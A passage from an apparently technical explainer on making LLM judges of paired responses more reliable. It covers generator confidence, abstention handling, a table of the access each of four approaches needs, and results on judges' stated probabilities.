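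A generator's confidence could in principle help with such shared errors, because it comes from outside both judges. It could also help on pairs where the judge abstains. The five-arm test can check this by reporting those pairs separately, if there are enough of them. If a judge abstains on half of its pairs, collecting 980 abstentions takes about 1,960 pairs.

### What access each approach needs

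| Approach | Generators' token probabilities | Access to the judge | Human labels needed for setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the prompt | Yes, for both responses | Ordinary text access | None |
| Judge trained on confidence | Yes, for both responses | Ability to fine-tune | Several hundred pairs |
| SCOPE | No | Verdict probabilities in both orders | A calibration set, 1,000 pairs in the published tests |
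| Escalation from Jev | No | Jev's probabilities and text access to a stronger judge | About 100 pairs per type of task |

All four approaches need further labelled pairs to check that they work. The two that use the judge's confidence don't need the generators' probabilities, so they are the only practical choice for most comparisons of commercial models in 2026.

When a judge's token probabilities are unavailable, the judge can still include a probability in its answer. Badshah and colleagues found that these stated probabilities were no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones for the four older judges they tested, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.50. Stated probabilities worked much better for GPT-6 Astra in the tests by Li and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.
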